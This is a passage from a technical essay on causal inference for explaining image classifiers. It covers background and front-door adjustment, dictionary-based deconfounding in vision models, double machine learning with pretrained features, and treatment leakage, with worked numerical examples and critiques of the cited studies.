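Imai and Nakamura (2025), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, studied how violent 9,316 photographs of protests looked to people. Night-time photographs looked more violent (a correlation of 0.21), but they were also more likely to show fire, smoke and police. Imai and Nakamura expected the effect of night-time itself to be small. A neural network estimated a much larger effect when it adjusted using the raw pixels than when it used an image generator's internal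 representation.

This does not contradict the zero derived above, which applies to a classifier and to exact conditioning. A network trained on a few thousand photographs compresses the pixels instead of holding each one fixed, and its estimate depends on what it discards. The comparison shows how much the estimate depends on the form in which the network receives the image, but not how far off either estimate was, because the true effect is unknown.

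### Holding only the background fixed

A less drastic option is to adjust only for the pixels outside the car. This background still shows the road and the bicycles, and at first sight it does not reveal whether the image contains a car.

For this to work, the car must not change the background. Imai and Nakamura make a similar assumption in their own method: the control features must not be a function of the feature under study, and must not determine it. Real objects often violate both parts. Suppose a classifier for "traffic" has the output

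f = 0.1 + 0.5 · car + 0.3 · shadow

where "shadow" means a car's shadow on the ground, and every car casts one on sunny days, which are half of all days. Adding a car raises the score by 0.5 directly and by another 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 on average through its shadow, for a total of 0.65. An analyst who holds the background fixed finds no comparison for pictures with a shadow, because all of them contain a car. The pictures without a shadow give an effect of 0.5. That is the effect of a car pasted into the scene without its shadow.

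A car can also hide a bicycle. Suppose this happens in a fifth of the scenes that contain both. Putting a car into every street scene would then reduce the share of pictures with a visible bicycle from 50% to 40%, and the average output of the bicycle classifier from 0.50 to 0.42. But the classifier gives the same output for two pictures with the same visible background, whether or not there is a car, so the adjusted effect is zero instead of −0.08.

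Framing is harder to quantify. A photographer may step back to fit a car into the picture, which makes everything else smaller, or point the camera away from the pavement where the bicycles are. The car then affects nearly every pixel. Cutting the car out also leaves a car-shaped hole, which reveals the concept as clearly as the car did.

Gui and Veitch divide a text into the parts affected only by the treatment, the parts affected only by other factors, and the parts affected by both. In a street scene, these could be the car's bodywork, the buildings, and the shadow, which depends on the car and the weather. Background adjustment holds the last two fixed, so at best it estimates a controlled direct effect, meaning the effect of the car through its bodywork alone. Even this requires pictures with and without a car for every such background, which is impossible on sunny days because the car's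 shadow appears only when the car does.

The idea is sound when an object does not affect its surroundings. Goyal and colleagues built one set of test images by pasting a cut-out object, always at the same size and in the same place, onto photographs of bathrooms and showers. The pixels outside the cut-out are the same with and without the object. But anyone who can make such images can also make both versions of each image and compare them directly, so adjustment is unnecessary.

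### Front-door adjustment

Pearl's other well-known formula, front-door adjustment, uses a mediator to handle unmeasured confounders. In the usual example, smoking causes lung cancer through tar in the lungs, while a hidden factor influences both smoking and cancer but affects tar only through smoking. Measuring tar then lets researchers estimate the effect of smoking without measuring the hidden factor.

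Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Causal reasoning in typical computer vision tasks*, recommend this method when the confounder is unavailable. Their advice is for networks that learn to predict a label from an image, where the image is the cause under study and an intermediate representation is the mediator. For concept explanations, the image itself looks like the obvious mediator, because it lies between the car and the classifier's output.

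Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Inference with Conditional Front-Door Adjustment and Identifiable Variational Autoencoder*, list three conditions for a valid mediator:

- It intercepts every directed path from the treatment to the outcome.
- There is no open backdoor path from the treatment to the mediator.
- The treatment blocks every backdoor path from the mediator to the outcome.

The image meets the first condition because a car can influence the classifier only through the pixels, and it meets the last because nothing else feeds into the output. But the path car ← street → bicycle → image is open, which violates the condition on backdoor paths to the mediator. Front-door adjustment can deal with confounders that reach the outcome without passing through the mediator, but here all of the confounding passes through it.

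The formula shows how large the error is. With the image as the mediator, it becomes

E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] = Σᵢ P(i | C = 1) · Σ_c′ E[f(I) | C = c′, I = i] · P(C = c′)

The inner sum averages the output for picture i over both values of the concept. One of these values never occurs with that picture, but if we again use f(i) for the missing output, the inner sum equals f(i). The full expression is then the average of f(i) over pictures with a car, or E[f(I) | C = 1]. Subtracting the corresponding average for pictures without a car gives ConExp. For cars this is 0.64, the same confounded number the analyst wanted to correct.

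Xu and colleagues propose a conditional version for cases in which some measured variables W block the backdoor paths to the mediator. In their example, a patient's age may influence smoking, tar and cancer, so the analyst also conditions on age. For images, W would have to account for the bicycles, the road and everything else that connects cars with the rest of the picture. If we put f(i) into the conditional formula, it reduces to

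Σ_w E[f(I) | C = 1, W = w] · P(W = w)

which is ordinary backdoor adjustment for W. The analyst is back to needing the missing list of concepts.

A narrower mediator, such as the car's own pixels, might avoid the open path if those pixels depended only on the car and on unrelated randomness. But the front-door formula would then require the average output for pictures that show those pixels and contain no car, and no such pictures exist. The car would also affect the output outside the mediator, by casting shadows and hiding bicycles.

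### Why most pixel attributions avoid the problem

Many explanation methods show which pixels in a single image mattered for the classifier's score. Goyal and colleagues say that confounding is not a problem as such for most of these methods, because the pixels of a given image determine the output. An analyst can change some pixels, run the classifier again and observe the difference. Correlations between cars and bicycles in other photographs cannot influence the result.

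Janzing and colleagues explain this by distinguishing an object's true features from the numbers entered into a program. Those numbers cause the output, however the true features are causally related. This argument holds only if the outcome depends on nothing but the input. In an example by Chalupka and colleagues, a hidden coin flip determines whether an image contains a vertical bar and also makes some behaviour more likely. A second coin flip determines whether the image contains a horizontal bar, which influences the behaviour directly. Both bars predict the behaviour equally well, but painting a vertical bar into the image does not affect the behaviour. A classifier's output has no such hidden influence, so it is the same whether an image is observed or created.

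Changing pixels is therefore easy, but there are many ways to do it. A 512 by 512 colour picture consists of 786,432 numbers. A concept such as "car" has only two values, but changing it requires knowing what all those numbers should become. Chalupka and colleagues define an intervention on a visual feature as replacing the image with one in which that feature has its new value and the other relevant features keep theirs. Features can share pixels, as brightness and shape do, and sometimes no such image exists. A map of important pixels doesn't show what values they should take, so it cannot by itself support a claim about what would happen if the car were gone.

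Goyal and colleagues mention an exception for methods that change the pixels using a data-dependent model, and leave it for future work. Janzing and colleagues show how confounding can return, using their program that outputs x₁ and ignores the identical input x₂. To measure importance, the analyst removes one input at a time and replaces it with a new value. If the analyst draws the new value of x₁ from its distribution given x₂, it always equals the old value, so x₂ appears to contain everything the program needs. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.5 above average, and the Shapley value, a standard importance measure, assigns half of this to x₂. If the analyst draws new values without regard to the remaining input, x₂ correctly gets no credit.

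Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, use the first of these ways to fill in images. They remove a region and have an image generator replace it with something plausible given the rest of the picture. Suppose a perfect generator has learned the frequencies in the street collection, and we remove the bicycle from a picture that also shows a car. The generator puts a bicycle back 90% of the time, so the classifier's average output is 0.82. The bicycle's estimated effect is then only 0.9 − 0.82 = 0.08, although its true effect is 0.8.

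We can also keep a region and regenerate everything else. If we keep only the car, the generator adds a bicycle 90% of the time and the average bicycle score is again 0.82, compared with 0.5 if we keep nothing. The car therefore appears to support the bicycle score, even though the classifier ignores it. Chang and colleagues used this approach for most of their experiments. Their method searches for a small region that keeps the score high. It would usually select the bicycle, which keeps the score at 0.9, but it might select the car if the car took up much less of the picture.

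The error was probably smaller in practice. The best generator that Chang and colleagues tried filled gaps with texture that matched the surroundings. Among the filling methods they compared on 1,971 images, it marked the smallest area outside the labelled object. A generator that was better at predicting whole objects from their context would produce an error closer to the numbers above.

The other two methods that Goyal and colleagues name depend less on the data. *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) replaces a region with a constant colour, noise or a blurred copy, none of which requires a model of other images. Dabkowski and Gal (2017) point out in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* that such replacements can still mislead, because the classifier may respond to a patch of plain green as if it were grass and raise its score for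 "giraffe". They use similar replacements, but they also train a second network on 250,000 images to predict the important region. Once trained, this network runs without the classifier, so it could mark a region because such regions usually matter for the class, even if the classifier did not use it in that picture.

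## Vision models that use a stand-in for the confounder

Since 2020, many computer-vision papers have reported using backdoor adjustment on ordinary photographs, which seems to contradict Goyal and colleagues. The methods in these papers use a dictionary in place of measurements of the confounder. The dictionary is a list of vectors, usually from the training data, and the methods average the network's prediction over it.

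### Averaging over a dictionary

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Visual Commonsense R-CNN*, trained a network to look at one object in a photograph, such as a toilet, and predict which other objects are nearby. Other programs then use the features it learns to write captions or answer questions about images. Toilets often appear with sinks, so a network that learns from co-occurrence may represent a toilet mainly by its surroundings. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues aim for the adjusted probability

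P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, z) · P(z)

where X is the object, Y is the label of a neighbouring object and z is the context that confounds them. They acknowledge that nobody can collect all the confounders. Their dictionary has 80 vectors instead, one for each object class in the photo collection MS-COCO. Each vector is the average of an object detector's features over all examples of the class.

Computing a separate prediction for every z would be slow. A function called the softmax turns the network's scores for the labels into probabilities. Wang and colleagues average the scores before the softmax instead of averaging the probabilities after it, a shortcut called the normalised weighted geometric mean. Their scores have one part that comes from the object's features x and another that comes from the dictionary, so the formula becomes

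P(Y | do(X)) ≈ softmax(W₁x + W₂ · Σ_z g(z) P(z))

and a single pass through the network is enough.

The shortcut can be inaccurate. Suppose a label has a probability of 0.99 in one context and 0.5 in another, and the contexts are equally common. The average probability is 0.745, but the shortcut gives 0.91. According to the derivation in *Robust Egocentric Referring Video Object Segmentation via Dual-Modal Causal Intervention* (2025), the approximation works well if the function does not vary too much over the stand-ins. But confounding is most harmful when predictions vary a lot between contexts.

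In the simplest version, g(z) is the dictionary vector z, so the dictionary term is the same for every photograph and an ordinary network could learn it as a constant. Wang and colleagues tested this version on captioning, where it scored 128.9 on CIDEr-D, a measure of how closely captions match human ones. A network that learned from co-occurrence alone scored 128.6, and their full version scored 131.6. The full version weights the dictionary vectors using the features of the neighbouring object. The network is supposed to predict that object's label, so the dictionary term can carry information about the answer.

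Later papers fill the dictionary differently. *Towards Deconfounded Image-Text Matching with Causal Inference* (2024) uses the most frequent objects, genders, properties and actions, because Li, Su and colleagues consider it impractical to identify every confounder. *Causal-LLaVA* (2025) adds class averages to language models that also process images, to stop them from mentioning absent objects. *CausalVAD* (2026), a driving system, uses a learned stand-in. *CIGPose* (2026), which locates points on the human body, calls the backdoor formula intractable for high-dimensional vision and instead replaces features that appear to be confounded.

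Yang, Zhang and Cai (2020), in *Deconfounded Image Captioning*, blame a different confounder, the data first used to train a captioning program's image network. A program that has mostly seen red apples may call a green apple red. Backdoor adjustment would average over all the concepts in those data, but people who download a trained network often cannot get its data. Yang and colleagues therefore added front-door adjustment, with facts from a knowledge base as the mediator. This raised one captioning program's CIDEr-D score from 126.4 to 129.5 and another's from 128.7 to 130.7.

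### A grounding system from start to finish

Visual grounding is the task of finding the object that a phrase describes, such as "brown sheep looking at camera". Huang, Qin and colleagues (2021), in *Deconfounded Visual Grounding*, noticed that networks tend to look for sheep near the centre of the picture because that is where most sheep in the training data are. In their causal diagram, a hidden factor G influences the image, the phrase and the object's location. Holding the image fixed blocks one backdoor path, but phrase ← G → location remains open. Their system deals with it as follows:

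1. A language model called BERT turns each training phrase into word vectors, and the system averages them into a vector of 768 numbers.
2. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input and reconstruct it, reduces the 768 numbers to 64. This code is the stand-in for G.
3. A clustering algorithm sorts the codes of all training phrases into 10 groups, whose centres form the dictionary.
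4. For each phrase the system has to ground, every dictionary entry assigns weights to the words and produces a weighted average of their vectors. The system then averages the 10 results with equal weight.
5. An existing grounding network receives this new phrase vector in place of the original one, together with the image features, and draws a box around the object.

The extra steps added only 8% to the running time. With one grounding network, accuracy rose from 61.56% to 69.51% on the RefCOCOg test set, but only from 70.25% to 70.50% on Flickr30K Entities. Huang and colleagues attribute the larger gain on RefCOCOg to its longer phrases, which they say contain more bias than short ones such as "a man". But step 4 also helps the network pick out the useful words, which would help most with long phrases even without confounding. The paper's ablations, which change or remove parts of the system,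 all keep this step, so they cannot separate the two explanations.

### Why the stand-ins are not a valid adjustment set

Step 2 relies on the deconfounder, a theory Wang and Blei set out in *The Blessings of Multiple Causes* (2018). A hidden factor that influences several causes makes them correlate, so a variable that accounts for all their correlations should capture the factor. Huang and colleagues treat the parts of a phrase's representation as the causes, and assume that no hidden confounder influences only one of them.

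However, their autoencoder always gives the same phrase the same code. The data therefore never pair "brown sheep" with the code of an unrelated phrase, so overlap fails and the network has to extrapolate. *Deep Causal Reasoning for Recommendations* (2022) describes a dispute about a related condition, in which critics of the deconfounder wanted an assumption that the substitute contains nothing the treatment influences, and Wang and Blei replied that the causes must pinpoint the substitute. But if the causes determine the substitute exactly, overlap cannot hold for all of them together. D'Amour warned in *Comment* (2019) that filling such gaps with assumptions about the form of the model is risky without extremely strong prior information. Huang and colleagues call recovering an unobserved confounder "ill-posed in general".

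The way these systems learn is a more basic problem. Comparing cases within levels of the confounder requires knowing each photograph's level, but a dictionary only lists the possible levels. Wang and colleagues and Huang and colleagues instead average inside the network and train the averaged prediction to match the labels in the data.

Suppose such a network has to use the car in a photograph from the street collection to predict whether the photograph also contains a bicycle. The correct adjusted prediction is 0.5. Standard training instead pushes the prediction toward 0.9, the share of car photographs that contain a bicycle, however many dictionary vectors the network averages. With enough data and a flexible enough network, the network learns this ordinary conditional probability.

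Sorting the photographs into levels would help only if the levels captured the confounder. Wang and colleagues argue that objects can represent an unobserved context because they are its effects, as a stop sign is an effect of a traffic scene. Adjusting for such objects can still leave most of the bias. Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for busy streets and 0 for other scenes, and ignores cars. Half of the photographs show busy streets, and cars appear in 90% of these and 10% of the rest. ConExp for "car" is 0.80, although the true effect is 0. If stop signs appear independently of cars in 80% of busy streets and 20% of other scenes, adjusting for them lowers the estimate only to 0.67.

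Stand-ins can also contain things that should not be in an adjustment set. *Causal Attention for Unbiased Visual Recognition* (2021) describes a method that divides bird photographs by background and removes whatever distinguishes the groups. Birds in the sky have their wings spread, so the method removes wings along with the sky, even though wings help identify a bird. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their dictionary may contain colliders, and use an automatic test of causal direction to discard suspicious training examples. Without the test, the captioning score fell only from 131.6 to 131.5, so the score is a poor guide to whether the adjustment set is valid.

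In *The Role of Graph-based MIL and Interventional Training in the Generalization*, a study of cancer diagnosis, Pereira, Verdelho and colleagues (2025) built a dictionary by clustering a network's features for whole microscope slides. The clusters were meant to represent visual biases such as differences in staining. But for one of their best networks, one cluster contained only normal slides and the other only slides with tumours, so the stand-in for the confounder was the diagnosis that the network was supposed to predict.

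### What gains in accuracy show

Removing a confounded correlation should usually reduce accuracy on test images that have the same correlation. In the street collection, a predictor that guesses "bicycle" whenever there is a car, and "no bicycle" otherwise, is right 90% of the time. A predictor that ignores cars is right only half the time. If the correlation were reversed in a new collection, the first predictor would be right 10% of the time and the second would still be right half the time. Higher scores on photographs from the same source as the training data, as in the captioning tests, are therefore weak evidence of deconfounding.

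Errors caused by co-occurrence are more informative. Wang and colleagues measured how often captions mentioned objects that were not in the picture. With one captioning program, the rate was 10.4% with features learned from co-occurrence, 9.5% with features from a network that did not learn to predict neighbouring objects, and 8.8% with their own features. Most of the improvement therefore did not require a dictionary.

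Researchers often defend their dictionaries by showing that performance drops when random vectors replace them. Wang and colleagues' captioning score fell to 127.5 in this test. *Towards Context-Aware Emotion Recognition Debiasing from a Causal Demystification Perspective* (2024) reports average losses of 3.56% and 3.84% for two emotion-recognition networks, and takes this as evidence that the causal method is necessary. An earlier version of that work, *Context De-confounded Emotion Recognition* (2023), draws a similar conclusion, as does *Dual Causal Inference* (2026) for questions about medical images. But unlike random vectors, class averages and scene features contain useful information about images, and a network could benefit from it without estimating any causal effect.

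In *Critical Analysis of Deconfounded Pretraining to Improve Visio-Linguistic Models*, Cornille, Laenen and Moens (2022) tested DeVLBERT, which adapts Wang and colleagues' method to images and text. They retrained both DeVLBERT and the model it builds on so that the two differed only in the deconfounding step. DeVLBERT's reported improvement over that model disappeared. Two variants that departed further from proper deconfounding performed just as well as DeVLBERT.

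Cornille and colleagues also asked people to label causal relations between objects, and checked whether the models gave weight to the actual confounders. Some models did so better than chance, but they were not the ones that performed best on other tasks. This mismatch is the best evidence against treating accuracy as a sign of deconfounding. The test covered one family of models, so it does not rule out that other dictionaries help.

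Pereira and colleagues' results suggest the same conclusion. On one collection of slides, they mixed the hospitals in training and testing, and the dictionary raised the balanced accuracy of a standard network from 72.6% to 89.4%. On a second collection, they tested each network on a hospital it had not seen, and the same network improved only from 78.8% to 82.0%. If the dictionary had worked by removing differences between hospitals, the second gain should have been larger. Networks that also used the spatial arrangement of the tissue got worse with the dictionary in every comparison, by up to 7 percentage points, although many of these losses were small compared with the variation between test runs.

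### Robust prediction is a different aim

Most of these methods are meant to keep networks working when the data change, not to measure the effect of a concept. For example, Wang and colleagues use their features to improve captions, and Zhang and colleagues motivate causal methods with a network that learned to recognise sheep on grass but fails to recognise one in the snow. A method can make a network more robust to such changes even if its causal derivation is wrong, just as adding noise to training images can help without any causal theory.

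The right test is then performance on changed data. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) calls this interventional accuracy, as opposed to accuracy on data like the training data. Liu and colleagues point out that researchers must also specify which changes a network should withstand. Huang and colleagues offer some evidence of this kind, since their system's gains over the original network were often larger on test images that differed more from the training data. But the original network also did worse on those images, which left more room for improvement.

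An auditor could not infer a concept's effect even from good interventional accuracy. *Causal Graph Neural Networks for Healthcare* (2025) warns that standard measures of predictive performance do not validate causal claims. *Position* (2026) found the same weakness in explanation research. In its small, hand-picked sample of papers on the inner workings of networks, most gave a validation score where they should have stated the assumptions that make an effect identifiable.

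The dictionary methods also estimate a different quantity from CaCE. CaCE is the effect of a concept in the scene on an existing classifier's score, whereas the dictionary methods estimate the effect of an image region or a phrase on the correct label or location. A hospital that retrained its skin-cancer detector with a dictionary might get a more reliable one, but it still would not know how much a plaster raises the score of the old detector or the new one.

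## Adjusting for features learned from the image

The dictionary methods don't record the level of the confounder for each photograph. To adjust without these labels, an analyst can use a neural network to compute features for every photograph, then compare photographs with similar features. This is backdoor adjustment with learned features in place of the missing labels. Whether it works depends mainly on whether the treatment comes after the image or is part of it.

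### Images that come before the treatment

Suppose doctors look at a child's chest X-ray before deciding whether to prescribe a drug. Children with pneumonia are more likely to get the drug and also recover more slowly, so an unadjusted comparison makes the drug look worse than it is. The hospital has no list of who had pneumonia, but the X-rays show it. A drug cannot change an X-ray taken earlier, so the image is not a descendant of the treatment, and Goyal and colleagues' objection to conditioning on pixels does not apply. Overlap is also possible, because children with similar X-rays may get different treatments.

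Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, work out when features from an existing neural network can replace the X-ray in the adjustment. Write W for the image, Z for its features, T for the treatment and Y for the outcome. They need three conditions:

- Adjusting for the whole image would remove the confounding. This fails if doctors also respond to a fever that the X-ray doesn't show.
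- The features keep enough of the image to give the same adjusted averages, so that E[E[Y | T = t, Z]] = E[E[Y | T = t, W]].
- The features satisfy the stricter version of overlap.

No two X-rays have exactly the same features, so the analyst cannot sort them into groups. Double machine learning, which Chernozhukov and colleagues introduced in 2016, uses predictions instead. In its simplest form it has three steps:

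1. One model learns to predict the outcome from the control features, and another learns to predict the treatment from them. Each makes predictions only for cases outside its own training data.
2. The analyst subtracts the predictions from the actual values. This leaves an outcome residual Ỹ and a treatment residual T̃ for each case.
3. The estimated effect is Σ T̃Ỹ / Σ T̃².

In the first street example, we can use this to estimate the effect of bicycles on the bicycle classifier, with cars as the control. Images with a car have an average output of 0.82, and 90% of them contain a bicycle. A car image with a bicycle therefore has T̃ = 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 and Ỹ = 0.9 − 0.82 = 0.08. A car image without a bicycle has T̃ = −0.9 and Ỹ = −0.72. In both cases the outcome residual is 0.8 times the treatment residual. The same is true of images without cars, so the estimate is 0.8, which is correct.

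The method works with imperfect predictions because the two models' errors multiply, and the product of two small errors is much smaller than either one. With n cases, each error only has to shrink about as fast as n^(−1/4) for the estimate to have valid confidence intervals.

Functions of many image features are hard to estimate. If all we know about a function of d features is that its slope is bounded, the error in estimating it from n images shrinks no faster than n^(−1/(2+d)). With 1,024 features, halving the error would take 2¹⁰²⁶ times as much data. Schulte and colleagues found that the features of real X-rays lie close to a surface of only about 12 dimensions, and earlier theory shows that a neural network's error can shrink at a rate set by this smaller number. Halving the error then takes 2¹⁴, or about 16,000, times as much data. The error still shrinks too slowly, so they also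 assume that the functions consist of simple steps, each with fewer inputs than twice its number of derivatives.

Statisticians often assume instead that only a few of the features matter. Schulte and colleagues show why this is unrealistic for features learned from images. Suppose a single feature signals pneumonia. A network that mixed this feature with all the others would work just as well, because its next layer could undo the mixing. Training therefore does not favor keeping the pneumonia signal in one feature, and almost any such mixing spreads it over all of them.

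One experiment used 5,863 chest X-rays of children. A network trained on other chest X-rays computed 1,024 features for each image. The treatment and outcome were simulated so that pneumonia made treatment more likely and the outcome worse. The unadjusted estimate was far too low. Double machine learning removed the bias when its two models were plain linear regressions, but not when they were lasso regressions, which discard most features, or random forests, which split the data on one feature at a time. The same happened with 50,000 film reviews, where the confounder was whether the review was positive.

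In a harder test, the confounding came from five numbers summarizing the features computed by a second network. Double machine learning gave nearly unbiased estimates and reliable confidence intervals, but only when it used a neural network to predict the outcome. On a sample of 500 X-rays, features from the existing pretrained network gave unbiased estimates, while networks trained from scratch on the sample did not.

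These experiments show that learned features can replace an unlabelled confounder. But Schulte and colleagues created the confounding themselves, so they knew that the images showed the confounder and that there were no other confounders. A hospital would have to argue that both conditions hold for its own data.

### Features that reveal the treatment

In an audit of a classifier, the concept under study is part of the picture, so learned features are prone to visual treatment leakage. *Estimating Visual Attribute Effects in Advertising from Observational Data* defines this as the case where the features Z contain information about the treatment T beyond what the true confounders X* explain, or I(T; Z | X*) > 0, where I is conditional mutual information. The analyst can't use this definition to test for leakage, because it requires the confounders that the analyst is missing.

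Suppose the control features leak the treatment by revealing exactly which images contain a bicycle. Perfect models would then predict both the treatment and the outcome without error, and the formula would give 0/0. Real models are imperfect, so the estimate becomes a ratio of their errors. If the outcome model uses the leaked information to remove three quarters of each outcome residual, and the treatment model removes only half of each treatment residual, the bicycle estimate falls from 0.8 to 0.8 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.4. With other models it could rise instead. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (Wibisono and Wang, 2026) cites a similar warning from Tierney and colleagues (2025), who argued that features which encode the treatment can bias an estimate through poor overlap.

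The advertising paper proposes a method called DICE-DML to remove the leaked information. Its application is the effect of an influencer's skin tone on the number of likes an Instagram post receives. The method works as follows:

1. For each photograph, a program makes a second version in which the skin is lighter or darker.
2. An existing network computes 2,048 features for both versions, and a smaller network, the encoder, compresses them to 512.
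3. Further networks look at the difference between the two sets of compressed features and try to guess which version has the darker skin. The encoder learns to make them fail. Since both versions have the same background, the background should cancel out of the difference and give no clues.
4. A projection removes 95% of whatever part of the features still points in the direction of the difference.
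5. Double machine learning uses the cleaned features as controls.

The paper calls the edited pictures deepfakes, but the program made them by shifting skin colours. The paper uses them only to train the encoder and does not treat them as real counterfactuals.

In simulations with known effects, the method had a much smaller error than double machine learning with the original features. The Instagram estimates, from 232,089 posts, also changed a lot:

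| Control features | Error in simulation (RMSE) | Estimated effect of darker skin |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.168 | +74 likes |
| Original features | 0.317 | −1,455 likes |
| DICE-DML | 0.052 | −522 likes (p = 0.062) |

Adjusting for the original features did worse than using no controls, which is a warning against adjusting for whatever features a network produces. However, the researchers had added treatment information to those features to imitate leakage, so how much worse it did depends on how much they added.

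The ablation suggests that this addition accounts for most of the difference. An encoder with neither the guessing networks nor the projection had an error of 0.050, compared with 0.043 for the full method and 0.042 for the guessing networks without the projection. The plain encoder's features differed between the two versions of a photograph about as much as the original features did (3.57 against 3.6), so it had removed almost no information about skin tone.

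The pattern of the remaining errors is also a concern. DICE-DML reduced the original features' error by 97.5% when the true effect was zero, but by only 73% when it was 0.30 in either direction. If the original features had a similar error throughout, DICE-DML's error was about 0.01 at zero and 0.09 at 0.30. A method that shrank every effect by nearly a third would produce the same pattern. It would look excellent when there was no effect, but an auditor who used it would underestimate real effects.

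Nobody knows the true effect on Instagram, so the paper relies on a diagnostic, the outcome model's R². With the original features, R² was −0.003, meaning the model predicted likes slightly worse than the overall average did. The paper interprets this as a sign of leakage. With DICE-DML, R² was 0.63. But features that reveal skin tone still contain everything else in the picture, so leakage alone should not make likes harder to predict. A simpler explanation for the rise is that the encoder was trained partly to predict likes, which had the largest weight of its five objectives. The paper describes splitting the data for the two prediction models but not for the encoder, so the encoder may have learned from the same posts later used to test it.

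The paper measures skin tone from the lightness and colour of the face in the photograph, so a dim room can move a light-skinned person into the darker group. The colour-shift edits change the same pixel values, so removing whatever they change may also remove information about lighting, which the paper lists as one of the differences between the groups.

The estimate of −522 likes is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from −1,070 to +26. Four alternative pairs of prediction models, tested on 50,000 posts, gave estimates between −348 and −391, all less than 1.3 standard errors from zero. According to the paper, follower demographics, posting strategy and Instagram's algorithm could still confound the result, because cleaning the image features does not adjust for confounders outside the image.

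### A summary that predicts the outcome

Gui and Veitch take a different approach to leakage. Instead of training a network to forget the treatment, they keep only the information that helps predict the outcome. Their setting is text, and their theorem concerns the email example, in which a writer's tone A and other properties Z, such as the topic, produce the text X. A reader perceives the tone as Ã and responds with Y. The theorem has three assumptions:

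- Words that express only the tone influence the response solely by telling the reader what the tone is. The text contains all the common causes of the perceived tone and the response.
- Given the rest of the text, either tone is possible.
- Readers always perceive the tone that the writer intended.

Now define Q(a, X) = E[Y | Ã = a, X], the expected response to a text with perceived tone a. By the first assumption, once the tone is known, the words that express only tone say nothing more about the response. Q therefore depends only on the rest of the text, and the pair

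η(X) = (Q(0, X), Q(1, X))

is all that the analyst needs to adjust for. It is a kind of prognostic score, like the weighted sum of bicycles and roads in the street example. Suppose an email about an invoice has a 30% chance of a quick reply if it is rude and 50% if it is polite. Its summary is (0.3, 0.5) in either case, so the summary does not reveal the tone and the analyst can compare polite and rude emails with the same summary. This restores overlap, and the effect is

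E[ E[Y | η(X), Ã = 1] − E[Y | η(X), Ã = 0] ]

where the outer average covers only the polite emails. It is the effect of politeness on emails that were in fact polite, with the other parts of the text held fixed.

To estimate it, Gui and Veitch train a language model with separate outputs for polite and rude texts, which provide the two numbers in η. A third output predicts the tone, which discourages the model from discarding information about confounders. Another model then estimates the probability of a polite tone from the two numbers alone, which takes far less data than estimating it from a whole text. A version of double machine learning combines the results.

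They tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews of music. The treatment was whether a review had five stars or one or two, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. They simulated the outcome, with a true effect of either 1 or 0, and varied the noise and the strength of the confounding. The average bias ranged from 0.002 to 0.114 across the eight settings. A simpler method, which averages the difference between the two predicted outcomes, had a bias between 0.076 and 0.563 and did better in only one setting.

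The confidence intervals were less successful. The 95% intervals contained the true effect in only 57–87% of runs. That is much better than the simpler method's 0–2%, but someone who trusted the intervals would still be confident in a wrong answer too often. Gui and Veitch suspect that the intervals fell short because the language model's predictions were not accurate enough.

They also studied complaints to a consumer finance agency. Polite complaints were 3.8 percentage points less likely than others to get a response within 15 days, but after adjustment, politeness was estimated to raise the chance by 20 points. A positive effect is more plausible, although the true effect is unknown, and the simpler method gave almost the same estimate (19.5 points).

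### What the theorem would require of a classifier

The theorem's first assumption can roughly hold for human readers if they notice that an email is polite and don't care which polite words it uses. For an image classifier, the assumption would mean that the pixels expressing only the concept affect the score only through whether the concept is present. Every bicycle would have to get the same score in the same surroundings, whatever its colour, size or angle.

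Suppose a classifier outputs 0.9 for a bicycle seen from the side, 0.5 for one seen from the front and 0.1 when there is no bicycle. If the two views are equally common, the average effect of a bicycle is 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6. An image with a bicycle has the summary (0.1, 0.9) or (0.1, 0.5), depending on the view. An image without a bicycle has no view, so the best prediction of its output with a bicycle is 0.7, and its summary is (0.1, 0.7). No image with a bicycle has the same summary as an image without one, so overlap fails again.

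The analyst could instead use the simpler method and subtract the two predicted outputs for each bicycle image. This gives the correct 0.6 if the model for images without bicycles predicts 0.1 everywhere. But that model has only seen images without bicycles, and the classifier itself predicts their scores just as perfectly. A flexible model that learned to copy the classifier would predict 0.9 or 0.5 for the bicycle images, and the estimated effect would be zero, as it is when we condition on the whole image. The training data do not rule out this second solution, which the theorem excludes by assumption.

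Copying is a particular danger with classifiers because their scores contain no noise. By contrast, a person's response to an email depends on mood and workload as well as the text, so no function of the text predicts it exactly.

*Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* offers a partial check on whether a summary has kept enough information. If it has, and the noise in the outcome is independent of the treatment and the text, the errors in predicting the treatment should be independent of the errors in predicting the outcome. Dependence between the two sets of errors shows that the summary is missing necessary information.

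This check would work in the street example with the unlabelled road. Among images with a bicycle, the output is 0.9 if the road is visible and 0.7 if not. When these images also contain a car, the prediction error is +0.04 in 80% of them and −0.16 in the other 20%. Without a car, it is +0.14 in 30% and −0.06 in the other 70%. The errors are distributed differently with and without cars, which is a sign that the summary is insufficient.

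However, an estimate can pass this check and still be biased. Suppose the classifier responds to how much road is visible, not just whether there is any, and the visible area follows a bell curve of the same width in images with and without cars, but with a higher average when cars are present. The outcome model subtracts each group's average, so what remains has the same distribution in both groups, even though the road still biases the estimate. The check can also give a false alarm if cars themselves make the classifier's output more variable.

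Wibisono and Wang instead consider the effect of shifting the whole collection of images or texts towards those that strongly show a feature, which requires only existing examples. Among features that leave enough overlap, they search for the one whose shift has the largest effect. This could tell an advertiser what kind of picture to use. But shifting the street collection towards images with cars would also bring in more bicycles, so the result would differ from CaCE unless the analyst could first separate the cars from everything that appears with them.

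### Inferring the hidden confounder

A latent-variable model tries to reconstruct the missing confounder itself. Many models of this type are variational autoencoders, in which an encoder network compresses each case into a short code and a decoder network reconstructs the case from it. Training also keeps the codes close to a chosen distribution, usually a bell curve. In 2017, Louizos and colleagues adapted this design to causal inference in a model called CEVAE. Its code z stands for the hidden confounder. The decoder uses z to produce the treatment t and the proxies, which are recorded signs of the confounder, and uses z and t together to produce the outcome y. After training, the analyst applies the backdoor formula to the code:

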